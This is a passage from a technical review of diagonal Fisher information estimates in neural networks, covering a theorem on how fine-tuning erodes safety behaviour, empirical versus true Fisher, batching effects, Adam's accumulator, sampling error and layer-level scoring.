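The curvature-weighted distance travelled inside the subspace is then at least $\gamma t^2/2$, minus a term proportional to $\varepsilon t$ and a term of order $t^3$. Halving the square of $\gamma t^2/2$ gives a loss of skill of $\gamma^2 t^4 / 8$. Under this quartic law from the paper, doubling the amount of training multiplies this loss by sixteen.

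An example with two parameters shows this. Let $a$ and $b$ start at 0, let the loss of skill be $\tfrac{1}{2}a^2$, and let the fine-tuning loss be $ab - b$. At first only $b$ moves, because the slope of the fine-tuning loss in $a$ is zero. Once $b$ is positive, the term $ab$ pushes $a$ down. After time $t$, to leading order, $b = t$ and $a = -t^2/2$, so the loss of skill is $t^4/8$. At $t = 0.5$ the exact value is 0.0081.

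The bound on the drift is sound, but the quartic law does not follow from it. The proof subtracts an error of order $t^3$ from a gain of order $t^4$. For small $t$ the error can be larger than the gain, and the bound then guarantees nothing. The law itself can also fail. Suppose the fine-tuning loss stays the same but the loss of skill is $\tfrac{1}{2}(a + b^2/2)^2$. The Fisher matrix at the start is unchanged, and all three conditions hold with the same $\gamma$. But the growth of $b^2/2$ offsets the drift in $a$, and at $t = 0.5$ the loss of skill is 0.00003. The sensitive direction has turned as the parameters moved. Springer and colleagues allow for turning in an appendix, but there they require the coupling $\gamma$ to outweigh it, a condition missing from the main statement.

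The theorem also describes unconstrained training. Adding the Elastic Weight Consolidation penalty to the first example, with $\lambda = 10$, leaves the initial acceleration unchanged, but the penalty pulls harder as $a$ drifts further. At $t = 1$ the loss of skill is 0.0044, compared with 0.147 without the penalty. Springer and colleagues do not rule out defences that track the sensitive subspace during training.

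Their experiments test parts of the theory. To check that a few directions dominate, they computed gradients on 100 safe responses and projected them down to 4,096 dimensions. The eigenvalues of the resulting Fisher matrix fall off steeply. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because a matrix made from 100 gradients can't have more than 100 non-zero eigenvalues. They did not measure the third condition, on which the drift depends, in any model because it required too much computation.

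To see whether Fisher information predicts harm, one study fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, once by updating all the weights and once with LoRA, which freezes the weights and trains small matrices added to them. For each run, the study computed an overlap score, $v^{\top} F v$, where $v$ is the projected change in the weights. Another language model then rated the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

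| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Instructions, random sample | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Instructions, chosen to do harm | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
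| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

When all weights were trained, the overlap score was clearly higher for the two kinds of bad advice and the openly harmful answers than for the harmless datasets. But the instructions chosen to do harm scored like harmless data, even though training on them brought both models close to 3.7. The paper also lists school mathematics among the datasets with low overlap, yet training on it took Qwen from 1.24 to 3.42. With LoRA, overlap had no clear relation to harm. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, which would make the original model's Fisher matrix a worse guide.

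Even where the overlap score works, it is weak evidence for the theorem because it measures only where the weights ended up. It can't distinguish a path that bent into the sensitive subspace from one that moved into it from the start. Computing the score also requires the final weight changes, so researchers can use it to flag a model before safety testing, but not to assess a dataset before training.

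Harmfulness ratings rose in 26 of the 28 runs, so the increase is common in these two small models and hard to blame on harmful data alone. But the paper is wrong to say that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness. In its own results, Llama's rating fell from 1.11 to 1.10 in two runs, one with LoRA training on dialogue summaries and the other with LoRA training on school mathematics.

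## Which squared gradient is being computed, and does the choice matter?

Researchers have to estimate the diagonal Fisher that appears in the formulas for pruning and fine-tuning, and at least five different quantities are called by that name. They differ in where the labels come from and in whether the code squares each example's gradient or the average gradient of a batch. The choice can change a score by a factor of hundreds or reverse a ranking, although in some applications it barely affects the results.

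### Five versions of one score

Let $g_i(x, y)$ be the log-likelihood gradient of parameter $i$ for input $x$ and output $y$. With $N$ inputs, the exact version sums over every possible output, weighted by the model's own probabilities:

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x_n)\, g_i(x_n, y)^2 .$$

This is the diagonal Fisher for those inputs. Computing it takes one backward pass per possible output, which is fine for ten classes. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would need 100,000 passes for every position in the text.

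The sampled version draws a single output from the model for each input:

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} g_i(x_n, \tilde y_n)^2, \qquad \tilde y_n \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_n).$$

The estimate that uses a label $\tilde y_n$ drawn from the model's predicted distribution is an unbiased estimate of the exact Fisher. The empirical Fisher has the same form but uses the dataset's label $y_n$ instead. Kunstner and colleagues point out that drawing one label takes no more computation than looking one up, although people often defend the empirical Fisher as needing less. They also warn against replacing the random draw with the model's most probable output, as some implementations do. For a model trained with squared error, the most probable output is the model's own prediction, so the gradient there is always zero.

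The batched version averages the gradients of $B$ examples first and squares the result. With $M$ batches it is

$$\frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \left( \frac{1}{B} \sum_{n \in \text{batch } m} g_i(x_n, y_n) \right)^2 .$$

Van de Ven found this version in two popular libraries for continual learning, the study of networks that learn one task after another, and thinks it is probably the most common version in that field. He suspects it is popular because batch operations in PyTorch, a standard programming library for neural networks, return only the combined gradient.

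Adam's accumulator also squares batch gradients, but it collects them during training, so they come from many successive parameter settings. The other versions use only the final parameters.

Recent work on language models uses several of these. *FisherEdit* (2026), a method for changing facts that a model has learned, computes the empirical Fisher by squaring the gradient for each of 1,000 MMLU questions separately. *LAARA* (2026), a method for deciding how many trainable parameters each layer gets, uses "Fisher information" to mean a running average of squared mini-batch gradients. *Towards Efficient Reasoning in LLM-Based Recommender Systems via Model Merging* (2026) distinguishes its estimator, which uses observed responses, from the Fisher of the model. Usage also differs between fields. Kunstner and colleagues explain that statisticians often use "empirical Fisher" for the version that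 combines real inputs with outputs from the model, which machine-learning researchers call simply the Fisher.

### What the labels change

If the one-weight logistic model from earlier now gives output 1 a probability of 0.98, the gradient is $0.02$ when the label is 1 and $-0.98$ when it is 0, so the squares are 0.0004 and 0.9604. The versions differ only in how often they use each square.

| Labels | Average squared gradient |
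|---|---|
| Exact sum over both outputs | 0.0196 |
| Most probable output | 0.0004 |
| Dataset, every label 1 | 0.0004 |
| Dataset, 98% of labels 1 | 0.0196 |
| Dataset, 90% of labels 1 | 0.0964 |

The weight and the model's behaviour are the same in every row. If none of the labels in the dataset are 0, the empirical Fisher is 49 times smaller than the true Fisher. If a tenth of the labels are 0, it is about five times larger, and the examples with those labels contribute 99.6% of the total.

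Soen and Sun (2024), in *Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators*, give a decomposition that explains these numbers. Applied to the logistic model, with a share $q$ of labels equal to 1, it reads

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (q-p)^2 .$$

The first term on the right is the variance of the labels in the data, and the second is the squared difference between the model's probability and the labels' true frequency. In the last row of the table, these terms are 0.09 and 0.0064. The true Fisher, $p(1-p)$, is the variance of the model's own predictions. The sum of the two terms equals the true Fisher if $q = p$, or if $p = 0.5$, because then both labels give the same squared gradient.

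The empirical Fisher shrinks toward zero on data that a network has fitted. A large network can learn to give nearly every training label a probability close to 1, and the gradients for those examples are then close to zero. Most of the remaining score comes from examples that the network still gets wrong, including any that are mislabeled. The true Fisher also shrinks as the network grows more confident, but more slowly. When the correct label has probability $p$, the empirical value is $(1-p)/p$ times the true one, or about 1% at $p = 0.99$.

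### The objection to the empirical Fisher

Kunstner and colleagues examine two defences of the empirical Fisher. The first is that it fits the formal definition of a generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, a standard approximation to the Hessian. Such a matrix splits the loss into an outer and an inner function and leaves out the curvature of the inner one. For the empirical Fisher, the outer function is the negative logarithm and the inner one is the probability of the recorded label. The curvature of the loss then has the same two parts as in the derivation of the KL expansion: the squared gradient and a term containing the second derivative of the probability. The empirical Fisher keeps only the squared gradient. In the logistic model at 0.98, an example with label 1 has a curvature of 0.0196, of which the squared gradient supplies 0.0004 and the dropped term 0.0192. The approximation therefore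 discards 98% of the curvature on this well-predicted example. Kunstner and colleagues accept that the empirical Fisher fits the definition, but show that this does not guarantee accuracy. The split is not useful because the part it leaves out does not shrink as the predictions improve.

The second defence is that the empirical and the true Fisher agree once the model fits the data well. They converge at the minimum of the loss only if some setting of the parameters reproduces the true probabilities and there is enough data to find that setting. A small model may be unable to reproduce those probabilities. A very large model may be flexible enough to do so, but it can then also fit its training labels almost perfectly, in which case the empirical Fisher goes to zero while the Hessian generally does not.

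High accuracy doesn't guarantee that the two Fisher matrices are similar either. Kunstner and colleagues trained logistic regression on 1,000 examples to separate two clouds of points. The method implicitly assumes that both clouds have the same shape. When they did, the two matrices nearly matched at the minimum, with the classifier right 73% of the time. When the shapes differed, the matrices could differ badly, even though the classifier was right at least 85% of the time.

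Kunstner and colleagues are mainly concerned with optimisation by natural gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix before each step. Far from the minimum, using the empirical Fisher instead can make steps smaller where the slope is steeper, because dividing a gradient $g$ by its own square leaves $1/g$. On one regression dataset the resulting direction was at times almost opposite to that of the true natural gradient, though on one of the classification datasets the empirical Fisher worked well. They conclude that the true Fisher is the safer choice in virtually all cases where someone wants curvature. Methods using the empirical Fisher still often work, and they suggest this may be because the methods adapt to noise in the gradient, which the empirical Fisher does measure.

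### Does a ranking need less accuracy?

An optimiser needs the sizes and directions of its steps to be about right, but someone who wants the ten most important attention heads needs only their order, which doesn't change when every score is multiplied by the same constant. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses the empirical Fisher to approximate the curvature in influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence affected a model's behaviour. It justifies this choice on the grounds that only the ranking of the sentences matters to its results.

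The argument is sound if the error really is close to a common factor. For a network with two possible outputs, we can see when that happens. Let $s_n$ be the number that the logistic function converts into the probability $p_n$ for input $n$. Both versions are then weighted averages of the same squared sensitivities:

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \left( \frac{\partial s_n}{\partial \theta_i} \right)^{2}, \qquad w_n = \begin{cases} p_n(1-p_n) & \text{true Fisher} \\ (y_n - p_n)^2 & \text{empirical Fisher.} \end{cases}$$

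The labels only determine how much each input counts, so changing them cannot reverse the ranking of two parameters unless the parameters respond to the inputs in different proportions.

Suppose parameter A affects only one kind of input, for which the model gives output 1 a probability of 0.9 and every label is 1. Parameter B affects another, equally common kind, for which the probability is 0.98 but a tenth of the labels are 0. Both sensitivities are 1.

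| | True Fisher | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter A | 0.0900 | 0.0100 |
| Parameter B | 0.0196 | 0.0964 |

The true Fisher is almost five times as large for A as for B, while the empirical Fisher is almost ten times as large for B as for A. So the defence is weakest for specialised components, which respond to only some inputs and are often the ones researchers hope to find with an importance score. With more than two outputs, the label also affects which output's sensitivity counts.

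A researcher may still prefer the empirical Fisher. Parameter B matters for inputs on which the model makes confident mistakes, and someone looking for parameters to retrain might want to know that. But the empirical Fisher partly measures error, and the KL expansion no longer justifies reading a high score as a sign that the output is sensitive to the parameter.

### Squaring before or after averaging

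Averaging gradients over a batch before squaring them can reverse the order of parameters' importance scores, because gradients of opposite sign cancel. Suppose one parameter has gradients of +3 and −3 on two examples, and another has +1 and +1. Squaring first gives average scores of 9 and 1, while averaging first gives 0 and 1.

For larger datasets, let a parameter's gradient have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ over the examples, and let $\bar g$ be the average over a batch of $B$ examples drawn independently. The mean of $\bar g$ is $\mu$ and, since independent errors partly cancel, its variance is $\sigma^2/B$. The expected square of any random quantity is its squared mean plus its variance, so

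$$\mathbb{E}\left[\bar g^{\,2}\right] = \mu^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{B}.$$

With $B = 1$, the score is the empirical Fisher, $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$, which Kunstner and colleagues give in matrix form. As the batch grows, the $\sigma^2$ term shrinks and the score approaches $\mu^2$, the squared slope of the loss. If we draw batches at random from many copies of the two examples, the first parameter scores $9/B$ and the second scores 1, so the first ranks higher for batches smaller than nine and lower for larger ones.

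By this identity, the empirical Fisher is a variance only if $\mu = 0$. Otherwise it also includes the squared mean. It is still commonly described as a variance. For example, *Less is MoE* (2026) uses it to decide which expert sub-networks to remove from a language model, and interprets it as the variance of a first-order change in the loss.

We can try to correct for batching by multiplying the score by $B$. This gives $\sigma^2 + B\mu^2$, which is close to the empirical Fisher if the mean gradient is small enough. At a batch size of 128, the two terms are equal when the mean is about an eleventh of the standard deviation. The correction therefore works better near the end of training, when the average gradients are close to zero, than in the middle. *LAARA* computes its scores during training, when the $B\mu^2$ term matters more.

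Drawing the labels from the model removes the problem, because the expected gradient is then exactly zero for every input. This makes $B$ times the squared batch gradient an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher, a result that *Fishers for Free?* credits to Lin and colleagues (2024). The estimate is noisier than one made by squaring each example's gradient separately, since a batch of 128 examples yields one squared value instead of 128. For large batches, the standard deviation of that value is about 1.4 times its mean. Averaging over 100 batches reduces the relative error to about 14%.

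In a language model, a single response acts like a batch, because its gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients. Squaring that sum includes products between different tokens' gradients, while squaring each token's gradient separately leaves them out. If the model generated the response, these products average to zero, because each token's gradient has zero mean given the text before it. They need not average to zero when the response comes from a dataset, so two people who both compute an "empirical Fisher" from the same text can get different importance rankings.

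### Van de Ven's comparison

Van de Ven tested how much the choice matters for Elastic Weight Consolidation, which uses the diagonal Fisher to hold weights near their old values. He split MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs) into five tasks each, with two classes per task. A network trained on the tasks in order, for 2,000 steps each, with a separate output layer for each task. He tried a wide range of penalty strengths and ran each setting with 30 random seeds. The table gives the average final test accuracy, with standard errors, for each version of the Fisher at its best penalty strength.

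| Version | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 | Training time on CIFAR-10, in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 99.12 ± 0.16 | 84.91 ± 0.65 | 972 |
| Exact, on 500 examples | 98.93 ± 0.15 | 84.57 ± 0.72 | 668 |
| One sampled label | 99.12 ± 0.12 | 83.77 ± 0.72 | 817 |
| Empirical Fisher | 99.12 ± 0.12 | 83.28 ± 0.77 | 817 |
| Batches of 128 | 99.11 ± 0.16 | 83.38 ± 0.66 | 667 |
| No penalty | 85.41 ± 0.88 | 69.53 ± 1.34 | 627 |

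The versions tie on the digits. On the photographs, van de Ven finds the exact version substantially better, but its lead over the empirical Fisher is 1.63 points, only about 1.6 times the standard error of the difference if the runs are independent. Every version gains at least 13 points over training without a penalty, so using a Fisher penalty mattered far more than the choice of version.

The differences are clearer in the penalty strength. On the digits, the batched version needed a strength orders of magnitude larger than the exact version. The batch-size identity predicts a factor of about 128 between the batched version and the empirical Fisher if the mean gradients are near zero. Because of these differences, van de Ven advises against copying a penalty strength from another paper unless the two implementations are the same. (His printed formula sums the gradients in a batch instead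 of averaging them. That would make the scores larger and the best strength smaller, so his code presumably averages.)

He also recommends computing the exact version on fewer examples when time is short. This is good advice for his networks, where using 500 examples gave nearly the same accuracy as using the full set and added 41 seconds to training instead of 345. But each task had two classes, so the exact version needed only two gradients per image. For a language model, the sum over outputs requires the most computation, so sampling a label is the practical way to avoid using the dataset's labels.

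### Reusing Adam's accumulator

Computing any of these scores takes extra time after training, from 2.5 seconds to about 14 hours in the experiments of *Fishers for Free?*. Training with Adam already produces an average of squared gradients, so the paper tests whether that average can replace the diagonal Fisher. It calls the substitute the "Squisher" and tests it in six settings, each based on an existing method that uses Fisher information.

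| Use of the score | Empirical Fisher | Accumulator | Comparison without either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging eight T5 language models | 53.6 | 58.0 | 48.5 (plain averaging) |
| Merging RoBERTa models by gradient matching | 93.99 | 94.00 | 93.88 (plain averaging) |
| Pruning 75% of an image classifier | 64.8 | 63.9 | 58.8 (random choice) |
| Choosing which fine-tuned BERT weights to keep | 82.4 | 82.3 | 73.2 (random choice) |
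| Predicting the most helpful earlier task | 0.421 | 0.468 | 0.136 (largest dataset first) |
| Protecting old tasks on Split CIFAR-100 | 75.96 | 75.30 | 61.82 (no penalty) |

The fifth row is the reciprocal of the rank given to the best task, averaged over ten classification and regression tasks. The other rows are average test scores, mostly accuracies, in per cent. In these results the accumulator does about as well as the score it replaces, and usually much better than the simple alternative.

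The paper calls its reference method "the Fisher", but it is the empirical Fisher. The experiments therefore show that one approximation can replace another, but do not establish how either compares with the true Fisher.

They also measure performance on a task, an indirect test of whether two rankings agree. In pruning, both scores are multiplied by the squared weight, so they share much of their information regardless of the gradients. The merging result depends on which checkpoints are merged. The accumulator led by 58.0 to 53.6 with fully trained models, but trailed by 55.1 to 59.0 with the checkpoints that had the highest individual accuracy. Shortening the training before pruning from 15 epochs to 10 also changed the order, with the accumulator at 64.3 and the empirical Fisher at 64.0, though that gap is well within the variation between runs.

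The paper reports that the accumulator did slightly better on all three continual-learning benchmarks, but its detailed results show slightly lower scores on all three in the setting it focuses on, where the network is told which task each input belongs to. When the network also had to identify the task, the accumulator reached 29.64% on MNIST with scrambled pixels, compared with 48.25% for the empirical Fisher and 46.73% without any penalty. Elastic Weight Consolidation is known to do poorly in this harder setting, so the case is unusual, but the accumulator did much worse there than no penalty at all.

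Five of the six methods in the table depend only on relative scores, so the scale of the accumulator has no effect on them. The sixth, the Elastic Weight Consolidation penalty, does depend on scale. Using the accumulator with the penalty strength chosen for the empirical Fisher gave 61.53% on Split CIFAR-100, no better than the 61.82% without a penalty. Rescaling the accumulator raised this to 75.30%. The paper's derivation and the batch-size identity both suggest multiplying by the batch size, but multiplying by the number of examples in the dataset worked best in the experiments. The paper offers this as a starting point for tuning, without a theoretical justification.

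How far back does the accumulator reach? With Adam's decay rate $\beta_2$, the weight on the most recent $t$ steps is $1 - \beta_2^t$, which reaches $1 - 1/e$, or 63%, at

$$t = -\frac{1}{\ln \beta_2}.$$

For the usual $\beta_2$ of 0.999, *Fishers for Free?* gives this time as about 10,000 steps, but the formula gives about 1,000. Gradients more than 10,000 steps old carry less than 0.005% of the weight. The accumulator is more up to date than the paper suggests, although 1,000 steps can still be most of a short fine-tuning run. Lowering $\beta_2$ to 0.95 shortens the time to about 20 steps, but it reduced accuracy on Split CIFAR-100 from 75.30% to 72.80%. Replacing the running average with the square of summed gradients computed at the end of training gave 75.38%, so using old parameter values barely reduced accuracy on this benchmark.

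### Sampling error

An unbiased estimate can be far from the true value. In the logistic model with a predicted probability of 0.98, a sampled label gives a squared gradient of 0.0004 in 98% of draws and 0.9604 in the rest. These values have the correct mean, 0.0196, but their standard deviation is 0.134, nearly seven times as large. Reducing the relative standard error to 10% takes about 4,700 draws. With 100 draws, there is a 13% chance that no sampled label is 0, in which case the estimate is 0.0004, the same as for a dataset without errors.

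Soen and Sun (2021), in *On the Variance of the Fisher Information for Deep Learning*, derive the variance of such estimates for a large family of networks. For the logistic model with $K$ draws on a single input, their formula becomes

$$\frac{p(1-p)(2p-1)^2}{K}.$$

The standard deviation is zero at $p = 0.5$, where either label gives a squared gradient of 0.25, and it also goes to zero as the model becomes certain. But the Fisher information goes to zero faster, so the relative error keeps growing. The problem is less severe in an average over many inputs, because the inputs on which the model is undecided contribute most of the total and have small relative errors.

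With several inputs, the choice of inputs adds an error of its own. Let $F_{ii}(x)$ be the exact score on input $x$ and $V_i(x)$ the variance of a single draw there. Soen and Sun's later paper shows that, for $N_x$ inputs with $K$ labels each, the variance of the estimated score is

$$\frac{1}{N_x} \mathrm{Var}_x\left[F_{ii}(x)\right] + \frac{1}{N_x K}\, \mathbb{E}_x\left[V_i(x)\right].$$

More labels per input reduce only the second term, while more inputs reduce both. If every label requires one backward pass, it is best to draw one label for each of as many inputs as possible. The exact version removes the second term but leaves the first, so even an exact score depends on which inputs the researcher picked.

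The noise varies by layer. Soen and Sun trained a four-layer network on MNIST and drew 5,000 labels for a test image. The squared-gradient estimate had its largest variance in the last layer. An alternative estimate averages $-\partial^2 \log p / \partial \theta_i^2$, which has the same expected value in a smooth network. It had no sampling error in the last layer, because the second derivatives there don't depend on the label, but it was noisier than the squared gradients in the first three layers. Second derivatives also take a lot of computation in deep networks, and the alternative isn't valid for networks with ReLU units, a common type whose response has a sharp corner.

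### Checking that a ranking is stable

A simple test for noise is to split the examples in half at random, compute the scores on each half and compare the rankings. The rankings can be compared with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

The correlation between rankings can also show whether a ranking carries over to other kinds of text. *NanoZK* (2026), a system for proving that a provider ran the language model it claims to have run, uses Fisher scores to decide which layers to check. The scores came from 1,000 prompts based on Wikipedia text. The layer ranking from these scores had a correlation above 0.88 with rankings from other natural-language sources, including medical abstracts and chat logs, and 0.79 with a ranking from computer code.

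Two rankings can be highly correlated and still disagree about the top components, which are often the only ones anyone uses. In a model with 12 layers, the top-ranked layer can drop to eighth place while all the others keep their order, and the correlation is still 0.80. It therefore helps to count how many of the top components the two rankings share and compare this with chance. Two random choices of 10% of the components share about a tenth of their members.

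Agreement between halves of the data rules out sampling noise, but not a bias that affects both halves. The empirical Fisher can be repeatable and still rank parameter B above parameter A. Testing for such a bias requires keeping the inputs fixed and changing the estimator, for example by replacing the dataset's labels with draws from the model, or by squaring each example's gradient separately instead of in batches. If the halves agree but the ranking changes with the labels, more data of the same kind won't settle the order.

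## Can scores be compared between components, or between equivalent versions of a model?

Even a good estimate of the diagonal Fisher gives one number per weight, while researchers usually want one number per attention head, matrix or layer. They can combine the numbers in several ways, and the choice can reverse the ranking of two components. Comparison is also difficult because many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function, and switching from one set to another can change every score.

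### Scoring a component as a whole

Suppose component A has 1,000 weights, each with a diagonal Fisher value of 0.002, and component B has 100 weights, each with a value of 0.01. Adding the values gives 2 for A and 1 for B. Averaging them gives 0.002 for A and 0.01 for B, so B's score is now five times A's.

Both calculations follow from the KL expansion, but they assume different changes. If every weight moves by an independent random amount with mean square $\varepsilon^2$, the off-diagonal terms average out, as they do for rounding errors, and the expected shift in the output is

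$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2 \sum_i F_{ii}.$$

So the sum is the right score when every weight receives equal noise. If each component instead moves by the same total squared distance $D^2$, spread evenly over its $n$ weights, the mean squared change per weight is $D^2/n$, which is smaller for larger components. The expected shift is then $D^2/2$ times the average score, making the average the right score. A large component scores higher under the sum partly because it has more weights to disturb.

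A different approach ignores the individual weights. Multiply the component's output $a$ by a number $m$, which is 1 in the trained network, and take the derivative of the log-probability with respect to $m$:

$$\left.\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial m}\right|_{m=1} = a^{\top}\, \nabla_a \log p.$$

In 2019, Michel, Levy and Neubig scored attention heads by the average absolute value of derivatives of this kind. The 2022 pruning method by Kwon and colleagues squares the derivative instead, which gives the Fisher information of the multiplier $m$. Removing the component changes $m$ from 1 to 0, so half of this Fisher information is a removal score for the whole component.

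The multiplier's Fisher information also includes interactions between weights, which a sum of per-weight scores leaves out. If the component's output is linear in its weights $\theta$, multiplying the output by $m$ is the same as multiplying every weight by $m$. The derivative with respect to $m$ is then $\theta^{\top} g$, and its average square is $\theta^{\top} F\, \theta$, which includes the off-diagonal entries of $F$. In the two-weight pruning example, where all four entries of $F$ are 1, half the multiplier's Fisher information is 18 for the weights 3 and 3, and 0 for the weights 3 and −3. These values equal the actual increases in loss from removing both weights, whereas the individual removal scores add up to 9 in both cases.

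A score based on the multiplier measures only sensitivity to scaling a component's output up or down, so a component can have a low score even though changing the direction of its output would matter a great deal. Removing a component also changes its multiplier from 1 to 0, which is a large step, so the estimate can fail for confident predictions, as it does for single weights.

### Which layers score highest?

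Published layer profiles disagree, partly because researchers score different quantities. Pang and colleagues averaged over each layer, but the transformer layers of a Llama model all have the same number of weights, so a sum would have ranked them identically. They compared the ranking with a measure that needs no gradients, the cosine similarity between a token's representation as it enters a layer and as it leaves. The similarity is 1 if the layer doesn't change the representation's direction. Over four models and two tasks, Pang and colleagues found rank correlations between −0.76 and −0.91, so the layers that change the representation most tend to have the highest scores. (The significance values for the smallest model fit 32 layers, but Llama-3.2-1B has 16. With 16, a correlation of −0.82 has a p-value of about 0.0001 instead of the printed $10^{-8}$, which is still strong evidence.)

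The highest scores in those Llama models were mostly in the early layers. *LAARA* reports almost the opposite for DeBERTa-v3, a language model for classification: the last of its 12 layers scored nearly 100 times as high as the first. But these scores come from LoRA adapters, not from the model's own weights. Each adapter is a product $BA$ of two small matrices. If $Z$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that product, the chain rule gives

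$$\nabla_A L = B^{\top} Z, \qquad \nabla_B L = Z A^{\top}.$$

Training starts with $B$ at zero, so the gradient of $A$ is zero at first and tends to grow as $B$ grows. The score of $A$ therefore partly reflects how much $B$ has already changed. This may help explain why the correlation between gradient and depth is 0.97 for $A$ but only 0.69 for $B$. *LAARA* rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 within each type of matrix before combining them, which prevents one type from dominating.

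*LAARA* also offers a proof that gradients must grow towards the output, but the proof assumes that no layer amplifies the gradient as it passes backwards. A transformer layer adds its result to its input, so it can easily amplify the gradient. The Llama profile also isn't monotonic. The rising profile is therefore better read as an observation about those adapters than as a general property of transformers.

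Comparing networks of identical shape avoids the problem of size. In *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics*, Rochkoulets, Vrček and Šikić (2026) trained BERT models with 90 million parameters to fill in missing tokens. Five were trained on English text and ten on DNA, in two groups of five that split the sequence into tokens differently. All the models had the same architecture, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 5 billion tokens of training data. Using 100,000 unseen samples, Rochkoulets and colleagues summed the empirical Fisher over three groups of parameters and expressed each group's sum as a share of the total. Most of the total was in the transformer layers for the text models, but in the embeddings for the DNA models. The embeddings turn each token into a list of numbers before the model combines it with information from neighbouring tokens.

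They suggest that the DNA models fail to use relations between tokens. The groups are the same size in every model, so their size can't explain the contrast. However, the models used a standard library's default settings, under which the embedding matrix is also used in the last step of computing the output probabilities. A model that is unsure of the next token makes a large error on nearly every example, and those errors enter the gradient of this matrix directly. The DNA models were much less sure than the text models. Their predictions diverged from a uniform guess by about 3 bits with one way of splitting the sequence and less than 1 bit with the other, compared with more than 10 bits for text. Part of the embedding score may therefore come from uncertain predictions. Scoring the matrix's two uses separately would show how much.

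Size is a more serious problem in comparisons between matrices. Within each layer of a transformer, attention moves information between tokens, and a block called the MLP then processes each token separately. Wen, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *GradES*, tracked the gradients of both kinds of matrix while fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B. In the layer they plotted, the MLP matrices had two to three times the gradient magnitude of the attention matrices. The magnitudes are sums of absolute values over all the entries of a matrix, so they are neither Fisher scores nor corrected for size. In this model, an MLP matrix has 1.5 times as many entries as a query or output matrix and three times as many as a key or value matrix. Size alone could account for much of the difference. (There is also some doubt about what the plot shows, because the formula measures the change in the gradient between steps while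 the text also calls it the gradient's norm.)

The same bias affects the method, which stops training a matrix once its total falls below a threshold. Wen and colleagues report that training stops earliest for the key and value matrices. These are the smallest matrices in this model, and a smaller matrix falls below a fixed threshold sooner even if its individual gradients are just as large.

### Comparing a component with itself

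We can avoid some of these problems by asking whether a component's gradient is unusual for that component. Levin, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, did this for image classifiers, whose basic components are filters, small sets of weights that each detect a pattern. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, they average the absolute gradients of the loss over the weights of filter $k$ to get $s_k(x,y)$. They then subtract the filter's mean $\mu_k$ over a validation set and divide by its standard deviation $\sigma_k$:

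$$\hat s_k(x,y) = \frac{s_k(x,y) - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

Suppose one filter's score averages 10, with a standard deviation of 2, and is 11 on a particular image. Another's averages 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and is 2 on the same image. The first filter has the larger raw gradient, but its standardised score is only 0.5, while the second filter's is 5. In ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, raw gradients were largest in the early layers. Standardising largely removed the difference in scale between layers.

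To test whether high-scoring filters were involved in mistakes, Levin and colleagues took every ImageNet validation image that ResNet-50 had misclassified and removed the filters that scored highest for that image. Removing the top 100 lowered confidence in the wrong class by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for random filters. Removing about 30 corrected the most mistakes, but still only 12% of them. Confidence in the right class peaked when about 20 filters were removed.

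Images with similar scores also tended to be misclassified in similar ways. The nearest neighbours of a Great Pyrenees misclassified as a kuvasz, another large white dog, were also images in which the model had confused those two breeds, in either direction. In another test, Levin and colleagues fine-tuned a few high-scoring filters on one misclassified image, and this also corrected some of its neighbours.

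Misclassified images had higher scores overall, which Levin and colleagues take as evidence that high-scoring filters are malfunctioning. A simpler explanation is that a low probability for the correct label enlarges gradients throughout the network, as in the one-weight logistic model.

Standardised scores don't show which filters matter most in general, because each filter's score averages exactly zero over the validation set. A filter that is vital for every image gets the same average as one that does nothing. The scores are useful for finding what is special about a particular image, which is how Levin and colleagues use them.

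### The same function with different weights

When two successive layers of a network have a ReLU (a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero) between them, their weights can be rescaled without changing any output. For simplicity, this example leaves out biases. If all the first layer's weights are multiplied by 10 and all the second layer's are divided by 10, the numbers passed between the layers become ten times as large, and the second layer's smaller weights cancel the increase.

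The gradients change, however. If $\theta' = 10\,\theta$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial \theta'} = \frac{1}{10}\, \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial \theta}.$$

Because the scores use squared gradients, the rescaling divides every diagonal Fisher score in the first layer by 100 and multiplies every score in the second layer by 100. The ratio between the two layers' scores therefore changes by a factor of 10,000. The KL expansion still correctly predicts the effect of moving two weights by the same amount, but a step of 0.1 is now a much smaller fraction of a first-layer weight and a much larger fraction of a second-layer one.

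The removal score, $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta_i^2 F_{ii}$, doesn't have this problem, because the squared weight grows 100-fold while the weight's Fisher information falls 100-fold. Levin and colleagues' standardised score also stays the same if all the weights in a filter change by the same factor, because the raw score, its mean and its standard deviation then scale equally.

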